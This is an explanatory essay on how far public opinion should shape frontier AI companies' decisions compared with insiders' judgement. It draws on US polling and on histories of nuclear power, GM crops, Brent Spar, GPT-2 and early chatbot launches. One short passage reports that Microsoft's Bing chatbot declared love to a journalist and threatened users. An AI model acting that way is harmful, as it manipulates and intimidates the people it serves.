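# How much public perception should count in AI companies' strategic decisions, compared with insiders' judgement

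## The question, the two views and what the public thinks of AI

A handful of companies, known as frontier AI companies, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whenever one of them finishes a new model, its leaders have to decide whether to sell it to everyone at once, offer it to a few customers first, or hold it back for more safety tests. Suppose the company's testers judge the model safe enough, buyers are waiting, and a rival will probably release something similar within weeks. Suppose too that almost two in three Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. The leaders could count that as a reason to wait, or they could treat it as a matter for the press office and release the model on schedule.

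People disagree about how much weight the public's view deserves in AI companies' strategic decisions, and they often run three questions together: how much public perception changes those decisions now, how much it will in future, and how much it should. The answers can differ. Someone may believe that companies ignore the public today but shouldn't, or expect angry voters to force a slowdown but think it a mistake. Case histories are evidence of what companies do and, to some degree, of what they will do, but they can't settle what companies should do, because that also depends on who bears the risks of AI and who understands them best.

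Even the factual question of how much public perception influences companies' decisions is hard to answer. Outsiders can count concessions, in which a company changes a decision and gives its critics some or all of what they asked for. But managers may also drop an idea early because they expect an outcry. No protest then occurs, so a count of concessions will miss part of the public's influence. The count can also overstate that influence, because a company may claim to be responding to public concern when it does something it had planned to do anyway.

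### Whose opinion, and of what

Public perception is what people outside the AI companies think of AI and its makers, as shown in polls, media coverage and reputation. Insiders are AI companies' executives, researchers and other staff, who know about unreleased systems and plans. A strategic decision is a company's choice about what to train, when to release it, whom to serve, what to spend on safety, how fast to go or what laws to support.

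General public opinion is only one part of perception. A company also has a reputation with its customers, the engineers it wants to hire, its investors and the officials who can regulate it or buy from it. Perception can affect a decision through a different channel for each of these audiences, and the audiences may disagree. For example, most adults could dislike a company that nearly every young AI researcher would love to join.

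Companies also differ in which audience they need most. *Americans and AI 2026*, a report for the polling organisation Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 44% of US adults ever use OpenAI's ChatGPT and only 6% use Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so its income probably depends less on the average adult's opinion than on the opinions of a few thousand corporate buyers. But the average adult still votes for the people who write the laws the company must follow.

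### The view that perception decides

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, gave the boldest version of this view in 2023, when he considered how likely artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was to arrive by 2043. Most forecasts focused on technical difficulty and assumed that the field would keep attracting money and talent. Miller thought a moral backlash could cut off both, and could slow AI more than the harshest regulation or a formal moratorium.

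The argument starts from people's tendency to treat harmful things as evil, which helps keep those things from spreading. Once enough people had lost their jobs to AI, or had seen others use it for repugnant sexual products or for killing, they would come to see AI research itself as shameful. Researchers would then leave for other well-paid software jobs. Miller thought them especially likely to go because they are used to admiration and not to contempt. Investors would shun AI as many already shun tobacco and weapons. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing and legal advice would stay away for fear of being stigmatized too. Governments would find it easier to agree on limits, since it is hard to sustain a law against something the public does not find objectionable.

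Miller predicted what will happen but took no position on whether any of it would be good. Many industries are disliked, but stigma strong enough to make a landlord turn away a tenant is much rarer, and a country where half of adults use chatbots is not close to it. But the prediction runs to 2043, so three years without such a stigma do not refute it.

Others who worry about AI safety have made a more modest argument that requires only ordinary public dislike of AI. Employees who see something wrong are more willing to expose it if they expect public support. Companies make promises to please a hostile public, and even an insincere promise gives activists, investors and regulators something to hold the company to. A state attorney general, or a city councillor at risk of losing their seat, can gain votes by taking on an AI company. Companies see that risk and may spend more on safety, or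 at least on public relations, even if no bill passes. On this account, public opinion is much more effective for stopping things than for starting them, which suits people who want AI to develop more slowly.

The weakest part of the argument is the one about promises. A promise can also calm critics without changing anything, and people who make the argument admit that this is true of oil companies' green advertising. More importantly, they admit that Americans dislike AI but rarely think about it when they vote. They propose talking less about extinction and more about lost jobs and surveillance, which ordinary people find easier to fear.

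Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys from around the world in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. They came to a milder conclusion, that technologists who neglect the public's views may be making a strategic error, whatever their own goals are, because ordinary people will use AI systems, feel their effects and elect the politicians in charge of them. This is advice about prudence, so it would hold even for a company that cared nothing for democracy, provided that the public can help or hurt it.

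### The view that perception matters less now

People who doubt that the public can do much to an AI company, or that it should, give reasons of several kinds:

- Businesses pay much of the bill for AI, and a business buyer cares more about what a model can do and what it costs than about its maker's popularity.
- Use grows despite dislike: Gottfried and colleagues found 49% of US adults using chatbots in February 2026, against 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question in between.
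- Rivalry with China gives governments a reason to overrule a worried public, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for that reason.
- AI improves so quickly that by the time the public has reacted to one model, the companies are already training its successor.
- AI ranks low among the issues that decide people's votes.
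- Only insiders know the newest models, so outsiders are always judging something the companies have already left behind.

The point about insiders' knowledge is a claim about what companies should do, namely that they shouldn't follow the public because it lacks the necessary information. The other reasons concern the public's lack of power to move companies. An executive could fully accept the point about knowledge and still have to give way to angry customers, or could reject it, think the public is right about AI, and press on because a competitor would otherwise take the business.

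According to Ortutay and Sanders, leaders of the companies building frontier models have themselves called for a slowdown so that government regulation can catch up, which complicates the China argument. The debate over the speed of development therefore does not fit the description of a fearful public against confident experts, because some of the most senior insiders agree with most of the public and the resistance comes from the White House.

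Finance is a natural comparison for anyone who thinks unpopularity does a company little harm. Many people have a low opinion of the financial sector and little understanding of it, yet the sector mostly carries on regardless. The public rarely disrupts it, though in 2021 small investors drove up the retailer GameStop's share price and inflicted huge losses on Melvin Capital, a hedge fund that had bet against the shares. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a company with bad polls will do badly in business. But it fits a company that relies on corporate contracts better than one that sells subscriptions to households, who can cancel in a minute. Unpopularity also did hurt banks after the crash of 2008, when Congress tightened the rules on them.

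YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Both industries still make money in Britain, though under taxes and advertising rules that few other businesses face. Public dislike seems to have affected how they are taxed and regulated more than whether they survive, so an AI company that considers only its survival may overlook the restrictions that unpopularity could bring.

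### What Americans say about AI

Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost the same question every year since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

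| Year | More concerned than excited | Both equally | More excited than concerned | More concerned, under-30s only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Nearly all of the national rise in worry over these five years came between the surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT opened to the public. Since then the national figure has moved by no more than two points, although AI systems became much more capable over those three years. This gives some support to the idea that AI advances faster than the public reacts. It may also mean that people made up their minds early about AI in general, and that a question about "daily life" can't measure what they think of any particular advance.

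The flat overall trend combines opposite shifts among age groups. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Younger adults are also more likely to use AI. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 57% of adults under 50 said they used ChatGPT, about twice the share among older people. These findings are discouraging for executives who expect people to dislike AI less as they become familiar with it.

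The first row of the table may not be fully comparable with the others. The question list from Pew Research Center (2026) shows that the 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began by explaining what they do. The jump after December 2022 does not depend on that row.

Questions about the speed of AI development bear more directly on company decisions than questions about daily life do, and two pollsters got similar answers to them. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About a quarter thought the pace was about right. In Pew's February survey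 of 5,119 adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% were not sure. Pew let respondents say they were unsure, which seems to have drawn people away from "about right" and "too slowly" but not from "too quickly", so the finding that most adults think AI is developing too quickly looks solid.

It is less clear what the public wants companies to do. Someone who says "too fast" has not said who should slow down, by how much, or what they would give up for it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents to a September Quinnipiac University poll supported independent safety standards for AI even if those slowed development. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about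 as many said so of protecting workers. Only about half gave the same weight to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, the argument that carries most force in the White House.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers in 2024, but by 2026 distrust had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. This suggests that attitudes to AI companies are starting to follow party lines. The AP-NORC poll shows a wider gap on speed, though majorities of both parties said "too fast" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

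Although the public distrusts AI companies, some people find their products useful. Thirty percent of adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on their own lives. Over the next 20 years, 40% expect it to affect society negatively and 16% positively, compared with 31% and 23% for their own lives. Someone can believe that AI is bad for the country and still use ChatGPT, so a company that looked only at usage would overestimate how much people like it, and if it looked only at polls, it would overestimate how many users it will lose.

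In April 2025, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, and warned that small differences in terminology can produce very different answers. A single yearly question from Pew is useful for tracking trends, but it is weak evidence of what people want a company to do.

### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. British opinion is similar to American opinion. In surveys from October 2023 that Dreksler and colleagues collected, 49% of Americans and 48% of Britons thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% of Americans and 38% of Britons thought the opposite.

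In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI excited them, compared with 34% of Americans. Ipsos recruits online, and its Chinese respondents are richer, more urban and better educated than the population, so the true gap is probably smaller, but even a much smaller gap would matter to the argument about rivalry. If public pressure slows companies mainly in countries where the public is worried, it slows American firms more than Chinese ones. Whether that is a good reason to resist the pressure depends on how close the race is and how dangerous it would be to win it carelessly, which opinion polls can't establish.

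### How much the issue weighs

People's opinions on an issue do not show whether they will act on them. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, buy or act. Pollsters can measure it by showing people a list of issues or by letting them answer in their own words, and for AI the two methods give very different results.

Surveys find more interest in AI as an election issue when they give respondents a list of issues than when they don't. EconoTimes reports that in an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October 2026, shortly before the congressional elections, 35% of respondents given a list named AI among the issues most important to their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living and 69% for health care. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters, without giving them a list, which one issue they would most like to hear candidates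 discuss. Of these voters, 29% gave an economic answer, 9% named government ethics and reform, and 7% named immigration. AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear among the main answers.

A list reminds people of worries they have but don't usually think about. Unprompted answers are probably the better guide for a company wondering whether Congress will act against it next year, since candidates campaign on what voters raise. The 35% is closer to a count of the people whom a scandal or a good campaign might rouse, and a company planning several years ahead would be unwise to ignore them.

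Lawmakers' beliefs about how much voters care about AI matter as much as how much voters actually care, because lawmakers act on those beliefs. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in the spring and asked which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Among the staffers, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres. Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to reward. In the September AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and in a July survey by Pew Research Center, 51% of adults agreed with neither party's policies on it.

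National averages can hide places where AI already decides votes. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes angry local meetings from Minnesota to Virginia over data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Jobs may make AI a voting issue across the whole country, as data centres have in some counties. Until recently, people worried much more about employment in general than about their own jobs. In a British survey from May 2023, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 64% expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% were worried about their current job. That gap may be narrowing in the United States, where Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers now worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. People have a stronger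 reason to vote on AI when they fear for their own pay than when they fear for the labour market.

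## What public reaction did to earlier technologies and early AI systems

People on both sides of the argument look to history for evidence of whether companies give way to public wishes. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten valuable technologies that seem to have advanced far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. These include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, fracking and vaccines against strep A, which US regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, suspects that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think.

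*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) summarises an argument from *The Coming Wave*, a book by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman argues that societies have sometimes held off a broadly useful technology, as the Ottoman Empire did with the printing press until 1727, but never for good. Harrison replies that even a short delay can matter. That seems right for AI companies, because a company deciding whether to release a model cares about the next few months.

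The failure of an unpopular technology is weak evidence by itself that the public stopped it, since it may have failed because it cost too much. To show that public opposition was the cause, one needs to know what insiders and the public each wanted at the time and who got their way, and then to rule out more ordinary explanations.

### Nuclear power in the United States

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The usual account is that the accident turned Americans against nuclear power and finished the industry. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) hold a version of this view, blaming the accident for halting the growth of the US reactor fleet. But in 1983 Cohen and Lichter wrote in *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak* that most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy, and that activists, worried citizens and the mass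 media had taken over decisions that professionals used to make.

But the accident changed public opinion too little to support this account. According to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, Harris polls found that Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point just after it. Their lead was back to 19 points by August, disappeared temporarily in the autumn when an official commission reported on the accident, and was 12 points in January 1980.

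The answers also depended heavily on the question. Between 67% and 75% of people approved of a pause on new plants until safety questions were resolved, but only about a quarter objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. No more than a fifth wanted every plant shut. Most Americans seem to have wanted safer reactors rather than none, much as most now tell pollsters they want independent safety standards for AI even if those slow it down.

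The timing is stronger evidence against blaming the accident. Koomey and Nathan Hultman found in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that about 40% of US reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities placed their last order of that era in 1978, and they cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

| | Up to 1973 | 1974 to 1978 | 1979 and 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
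| Public support for more reactors | Large majority | Two to one in favour by October 1978, down from three to one | Lead drops from 26 points to 1, then recovers to 12 |
| Orders | Many | Few, with many cancellations | None |
| Construction costs | Rising by 1968 | Rising fast | Rising fastest for half-built reactors |
| Growth in electricity demand | About 7% a year | Slower after the 1973 oil shock | About 3% a year |
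| Spare generating capacity | 15–20% | 27–41% | 30–41% |

Koomey and Hultman count slowing demand among the most important causes of the nuclear industry's trouble. A reactor took at least five years to build, so utilities had to order one based on a forecast of demand. In the early 1970s, forecasts assumed that demand would keep growing by 7% a year. It grew more slowly, leaving utilities with about twice the spare capacity they needed for reliable supply. Interest rates then peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which was especially damaging to an industry that borrowed heavily for years before it sold any power.

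Construction costs had also long been rising. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes a rise of 15–20% in the year to March 1968. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* finds that costs rose by 190% between 1967 and the accident, based on 48 reactors started and finished in that period.

The accident made reactors then under construction slower and more expensive to build. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that they cost 2.8 times as much as reactors finished earlier and took 2.2 times as long. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, so high interest rates can't explain the increase. The figures come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to "Historical construction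 costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accuse Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of cherry-picking data and masking nuclear power's real costs. But Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules after the accident raised costs and delayed plants to some degree.

Public pressure may have contributed to nuclear power's decline by helping to produce the safety rules that made reactors expensive. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, found that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and attributed much of the increase to a regulator that kept changing its requirements during construction. Heninger could not tell whether activists had deliberately caused these changes or whether the regulator had no reason to care whether plants were finished. The cancellations before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident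 are evidence that the accident was not the main cause of the decline. They are weaker evidence against the public's role, because American protests against reactors go back to the early 1960s, when local people stopped one at Bodega Bay in California.

Slowing demand is different because it had nothing to do with public opinion of nuclear power, and it may well have been enough to stop new orders in the mid-1970s. Public hostility probably did more to keep the industry from recovering afterwards. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* describes Americans as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed only after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. In March 1999, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it.

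The politics have since changed. The Belfer Center's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* describes nuclear power as one of the few causes that both American parties support, and Microsoft has sought to reopen Three Mile Island to power a data centre. Yet the MIT Climate Portal (2026) counts only three reactors built in the United States since 2000 and more than 30 plans cancelled. If public hostility had been the main obstacle, its decline would probably have made more difference by now.

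### France and Germany

France built its reactors against the wishes of much of its public. *Nuclear Politics* (Jasper, 1990) draws on a hundred interviews with managers, policymakers and activists in France, Sweden and the United States. The three countries had very similar nuclear policies at the time of the 1973–74 oil crisis. France then built more reactors than it needed, the United States cancelled most of its orders, and Sweden finished its plants but decided to phase out nuclear energy by 2010.

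National differences in opinion do not explain this, since the French public of the mid-1970s was even more hostile to nuclear power than the American public, as James Jasper points out in Resources for the Future's *French Lessons*. The French government ignored the protesters for as long as it could, and in 1977 it sent riot police to remove those who had occupied construction sites. Opponents hoped for relief when the Socialists won the 1981 election, but the new government cut the programme less than they had expected. The French resigned themselves to nuclear power, and even became proud of it, only after that. By January 1986, 64% supported it and 27% opposed it, according to Multinational Monitor (1986).

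In France, public approval of nuclear power came after the reactors were built. AI executives may hope that the public will accept their products in the same way, but a state monopoly ran the French programme and riot police protected it.

West Germans protested against nuclear power about as fiercely as the French and achieved much more. Dorothy Nelkin of Cornell University, in Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, attributes this mainly to the openings each political system gave critics. German courts held up new plants until the industry could dispose of its waste, and the federal system let state governments refuse a project. In March 1979, soon after the Three Mile Island accident, more than 50,000 people demonstrated against a planned waste facility at Gorleben, and the premier of Lower Saxony declared that the project could not go on against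 such opposition. French protesters had no court, party or local government that could stop a project for them.

Germany started no new reactors after 1982. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, Angela Merkel's government decided to close its remaining reactors, and the last shut in April 2023. Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of this phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. This is a guess based on a few hours' reading, though Harrison has joined protests against AI and might have been expected to guess higher.

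Austria is the clearest example of the public getting its way. In a 1978 referendum, voters decided by a margin of about 1% against starting up a finished nuclear plant. The builders had already spent the money, so rising construction costs can't explain the decision. Nelkin notes that Austria had no nuclear industry of its own, which left its government freer to accept the result.

Public pressure can be powerful without being well informed. AI Impacts cites an estimate that shutting half of Germany's reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost far more than it saved in nuclear waste and accident risk. The insiders seem to have judged the health risks more accurately than the protesters did, but their judgement about money was much worse. American companies expected costs to fall with experience, and they started some reactors with as little as a tenth of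 the design complete. They had also assured the public that an accident like Three Mile Island couldn't happen. French planners, whom few people could stop, built so much capacity that they had to find uses for the electricity.

### Genetically modified crops

Europeans who disliked genetically modified crops could refuse to buy food made from them, whereas opponents of nuclear reactors could rarely choose which power station supplied their homes. Scientists alter the DNA of these crops, usually so that the plants resist insects or survive weedkiller. Companies such as Monsanto began selling them widely in the mid-1990s and thought them safe to eat, and American regulators agreed. In 2016, a large review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also found no good evidence that the foods were riskier than conventional ones.

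For *Go Mobilize*, Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours researching the history of genetically modified crops and surveyed six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The rise followed an outbreak of mad cow disease, the first shipments of modified crops to Europe and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Though unrelated to crops, the disease and the cloning made people suspicious of what scientists and officials were doing to animals and food, and newspaper coverage became much more hostile.

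Several European governments banned some modified crops in 1997, although the European Union had approved them. Friends of the Earth and other campaign groups pressed supermarkets to drop modified ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, stopped using them in March 1998, and the other big European supermarkets had followed by the spring of 1999. In practice the EU stopped approving new modified crops in late 1998, and in June 1999 five governments made the halt explicit by refusing to accept any more. This moratorium was never passed into law, but it lasted for several years and its effects lasted longer. By 2018, according to Harrison, European farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of modified crops and American farmers more than 70 million.

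World sales of genetically modified seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, so the industry had a lot to lose. In 1998 Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. The protests that beat the industry were mostly small. Harrison found stunts, such as an occupation of Monsanto's headquarters by people dressed as superheroes, and the destruction of test fields, sometimes in secret, but no demonstrations in the tens of thousands. The number of field trials that companies and universities ran in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

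Several conditions helped the protesters against genetically modified crops. Shoppers gained almost nothing from the crops, since most of the benefit went to farmers and seed companies, and Harrison notes that people were much friendlier to similar genetic technology in medicine. Green parties sat in several governments, and European rules let a few determined countries hold up approvals for everyone. Harrison warns against giving the supermarkets too much credit, because the national bans came first. Even so, Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, a larger effect than protest had on the German nuclear phase-out by the same estimates.

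Most American shoppers never had to choose whether to buy modified crops, so the spread of those crops doesn't show that Americans trusted technology more. Farmers bought the seed, most of the harvest went into animal feed, oil, sweeteners and fuel, and there was no national labelling requirement until 2022. American companies were as nervous as European ones when a modified crop reached consumers under a famous brand. Monsanto stopped selling an insect-resistant potato in 2001 after fast-food chains and food processors turned it down, while its modified maize and soya continued to spread.

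The potato case suggests that national character matters less than how directly a product reaches consumers who can refuse it. Among AI companies' products, a chatbot that carries its maker's name is more like the potato, because consumers can refuse it more easily than a model that runs unseen inside another firm's software, as feed maize reaches them unseen.

### Brent Spar

In 1995 public pressure overturned, within weeks, Shell's plan to dispose of Brent Spar, a huge floating tank in the North Sea that it had used to store oil. Shell's British subsidiary no longer needed the tank, and its engineers concluded that the best option was to tow it into the Atlantic and sink it in deep water. Dismantling it on land would be more dangerous for workers and much more expensive, and the engineers expected the wreck to do little harm to the sea. The British government accepted their case and gave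 permission.

Greenpeace activists occupied the tank at the end of April. Pictures of Shell's boats turning water cannon on them appeared around the world, and motorists in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark began to avoid Shell's petrol stations. Sales fell sharply in Germany, where somebody firebombed a station in Hamburg. Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, complained to the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in June. On 20 June Shell abandoned the plan, a few hours after Major had defended it in Parliament.

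Public reaction is almost the only thing that can explain Shell's reversal. Its engineers had not changed their minds, the government still supported the plan, and disposal on land had not become any cheaper. But the concession was small. Shell had to spend some tens of millions of pounds more to dispose of one tank, and could go on producing oil as before. A company will give up a disposal plan to save its petrol sales much more readily than it will give up its main business, and a demand that an AI company stop training larger models concerns its main business.

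The public campaign over Brent Spar is also well known for getting its facts wrong. Greenpeace said the tank held about 5,500 tonnes of oil. In September it apologised to Shell after discovering that its activists had taken their samples from a pipe, not the storage tanks. Independent Norwegian inspectors later estimated that there were at most about 100 tonnes of oil.

The error did not win the campaign, though, because Greenpeace published the figure only a few days before Shell gave in, when the boycott was already well under way. Many protesters objected to companies dumping anything at sea, and an engineering study of the least harmful way to sink one tank doesn't address that objection. In 1998 the governments around the north-east Atlantic agreed to ban the dumping of disused oil platforms, with exceptions for some of the largest. Shell cut up Brent Spar in Norway and used pieces of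 it to build a quay.

The engineers were probably right about the tank, and the public was wrong about its contents. But the engineers had no special authority on whether industry should dump its waste in the deep sea. Public pressure forced Shell to change course even though no one had separated the disagreements about facts from those about values.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of text in passable English. It withheld the full version because its staff feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam, fake news and impersonations. They published a version about a twelfth of the size and said they would watch what happened. The public had not asked for this caution, since hardly anyone outside the field had heard of OpenAI.

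Newspapers responded with stories about an AI too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused OpenAI of stirring up fear for publicity and making its work harder to check. Two graduate students built and published their own copy in August. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full program in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Insiders made this decision on their own forecast, which overestimated the harm from that program. Public perception may also have played a part. OpenAI's leaders could foresee being blamed if GPT-2 flooded the internet with fake news, and outsiders can't easily distinguish a wish to avoid harm from a wish to avoid blame. The leaders also had little to lose by waiting, because they had no product to sell and no rival about to take their customers.

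By the following year, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to restrict access to its models. It didn't publish GPT-3, the much more capable successor to GPT-2, but sold access to it through its own servers. This let the company cut off people who misused the model and charge for its use. OpenAI would probably have chosen this approach without public pressure, so GPT-3's restricted release is weak evidence that worried outsiders changed the company's decision.

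### Google and Meta before ChatGPT

Google had more to lose from an embarrassing chatbot than OpenAI did, because billions of people relied on its search engine to be right. Google described a capable chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but let the public try only a limited demonstration. The industry remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users taught it to make racist remarks. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the engineers behind Google's chatbots, wanted to release the technology. They left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

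OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that wrong answers from its products posed far more "reputational risk" to Google than to a start-up, so it had to move more conservatively.

Google held back from releasing a chatbot because it feared damage to its reputation, even though there had been no public protests against one. Reputation was probably not the only reason. A chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of search results and left less room for the advertisements that funded nearly everything else at Google. Executives with both concerns have good reason to emphasize reputation over profits when they explain their decisions.

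On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on tens of millions of scientific papers and other texts. Meta advertised it as a tool that could summarise research and write scientific articles. Users quickly got it to invent references and to produce an encyclopaedia entry on the history of bears in space. Scientists complained that it made nonsense sound authoritative, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed people who had misused it for fun.

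ChatGPT invented references, as Meta's tool had, yet by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users within about two months. Its better reception was due partly to luck and in larger part to presentation. Meta had offered its tool to scientists for scientific writing, where made-up references are disastrous. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to everyone as a free experiment, warned that it could be wrong, and had trained it to converse and to refuse many harmful requests. OpenAI also had much less of a reputation to protect than Google or Meta.

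Google lost the lead with consumers because it was cautious. Its managers declared a "code red" and rushed to announce a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer and De Freitas back. ChatGPT kept its head start, but Google remained one of the leading frontier companies. It had enough money, researchers and existing users to recover from a late start, which a smaller company might not have been able to do.

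Executives concluded that waiting was risky. Google introduced a faster review for AI products. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within days the chatbot had declared its love to a *New York Times* journalist and threatened other users. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay seven years earlier, but it kept the Bing chatbot available and limited the length of conversations.

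The lesson makes sense from a company's point of view, since the firm that went first gained users and investors, and the public forgave errors that everyone had expected to be ruinous. But it rests on very few cases, and one of them was the most successful product launch in the industry's history. The $100 billion fall also followed a hasty announcement, so it is at least as much evidence against rushing as against waiting. And the mistakes that users forgave were invented references and odd conversations, which didn't show how the public would react to a chatbot that had helped someone kill people.

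### Unpopular technologies that went ahead

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* that people underestimate how often societies hold back from developing technologies. Abandoned plans leave few traces, and people who do hear of them tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, an early Soviet version of the internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

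However, few of Maas's cases have much to do with the public. Most ended because of treaties, costs or quarrels between officials, and in the few where Maas mentions public pressure, it is only one of several motives. Some of the causes Maas gives are also doubtful. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time are a simpler explanation.

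The opposite mistake comes from how researchers choose their cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* aims to collect cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of its effects on others. Such a collection can prove that restraint is possible, which is a useful answer to people who call all technology inevitable. But it can't show how often unpopular technologies get stopped, because it leaves out the ones that went ahead.

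The missing cases, in which a technology spread despite public objections, include French nuclear power in the 1970s and the tracking of people online to sell advertisements. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of Americans said that the risks of companies collecting data about them outweighed the benefits. American opinion on nuclear power was never nearly that one-sided around the time of Three Mile Island. Meta, which depends on that data, nearly doubled its advertising revenue between 2019 and 2023. European privacy law and new limits on iPhones made tracking harder during those years, but most people who objected to tracking kept using the services that tracked them.

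Who stood to gain may explain part of the difference. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) gives uncertainty about this as the main reason for doubting that the group's own cases show strong resistance to temptation. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for, so a utility that cancelled a reactor gave up much less than society did. A company that tracks its users, by contrast, keeps the money it makes from tracking them. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the gains from AI more easily than those from nuclear power, in which case public dislike alone would have less influence on AI companies' decisions.

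## How customers and users change AI companies' decisions

People's dislike of a company costs it money only when they act on it. Customers who object can stop buying, or keep buying and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman named these responses exit and voice in 1970. Chatbots make voice especially easy because anyone can press a thumbs-down button under a bad answer.

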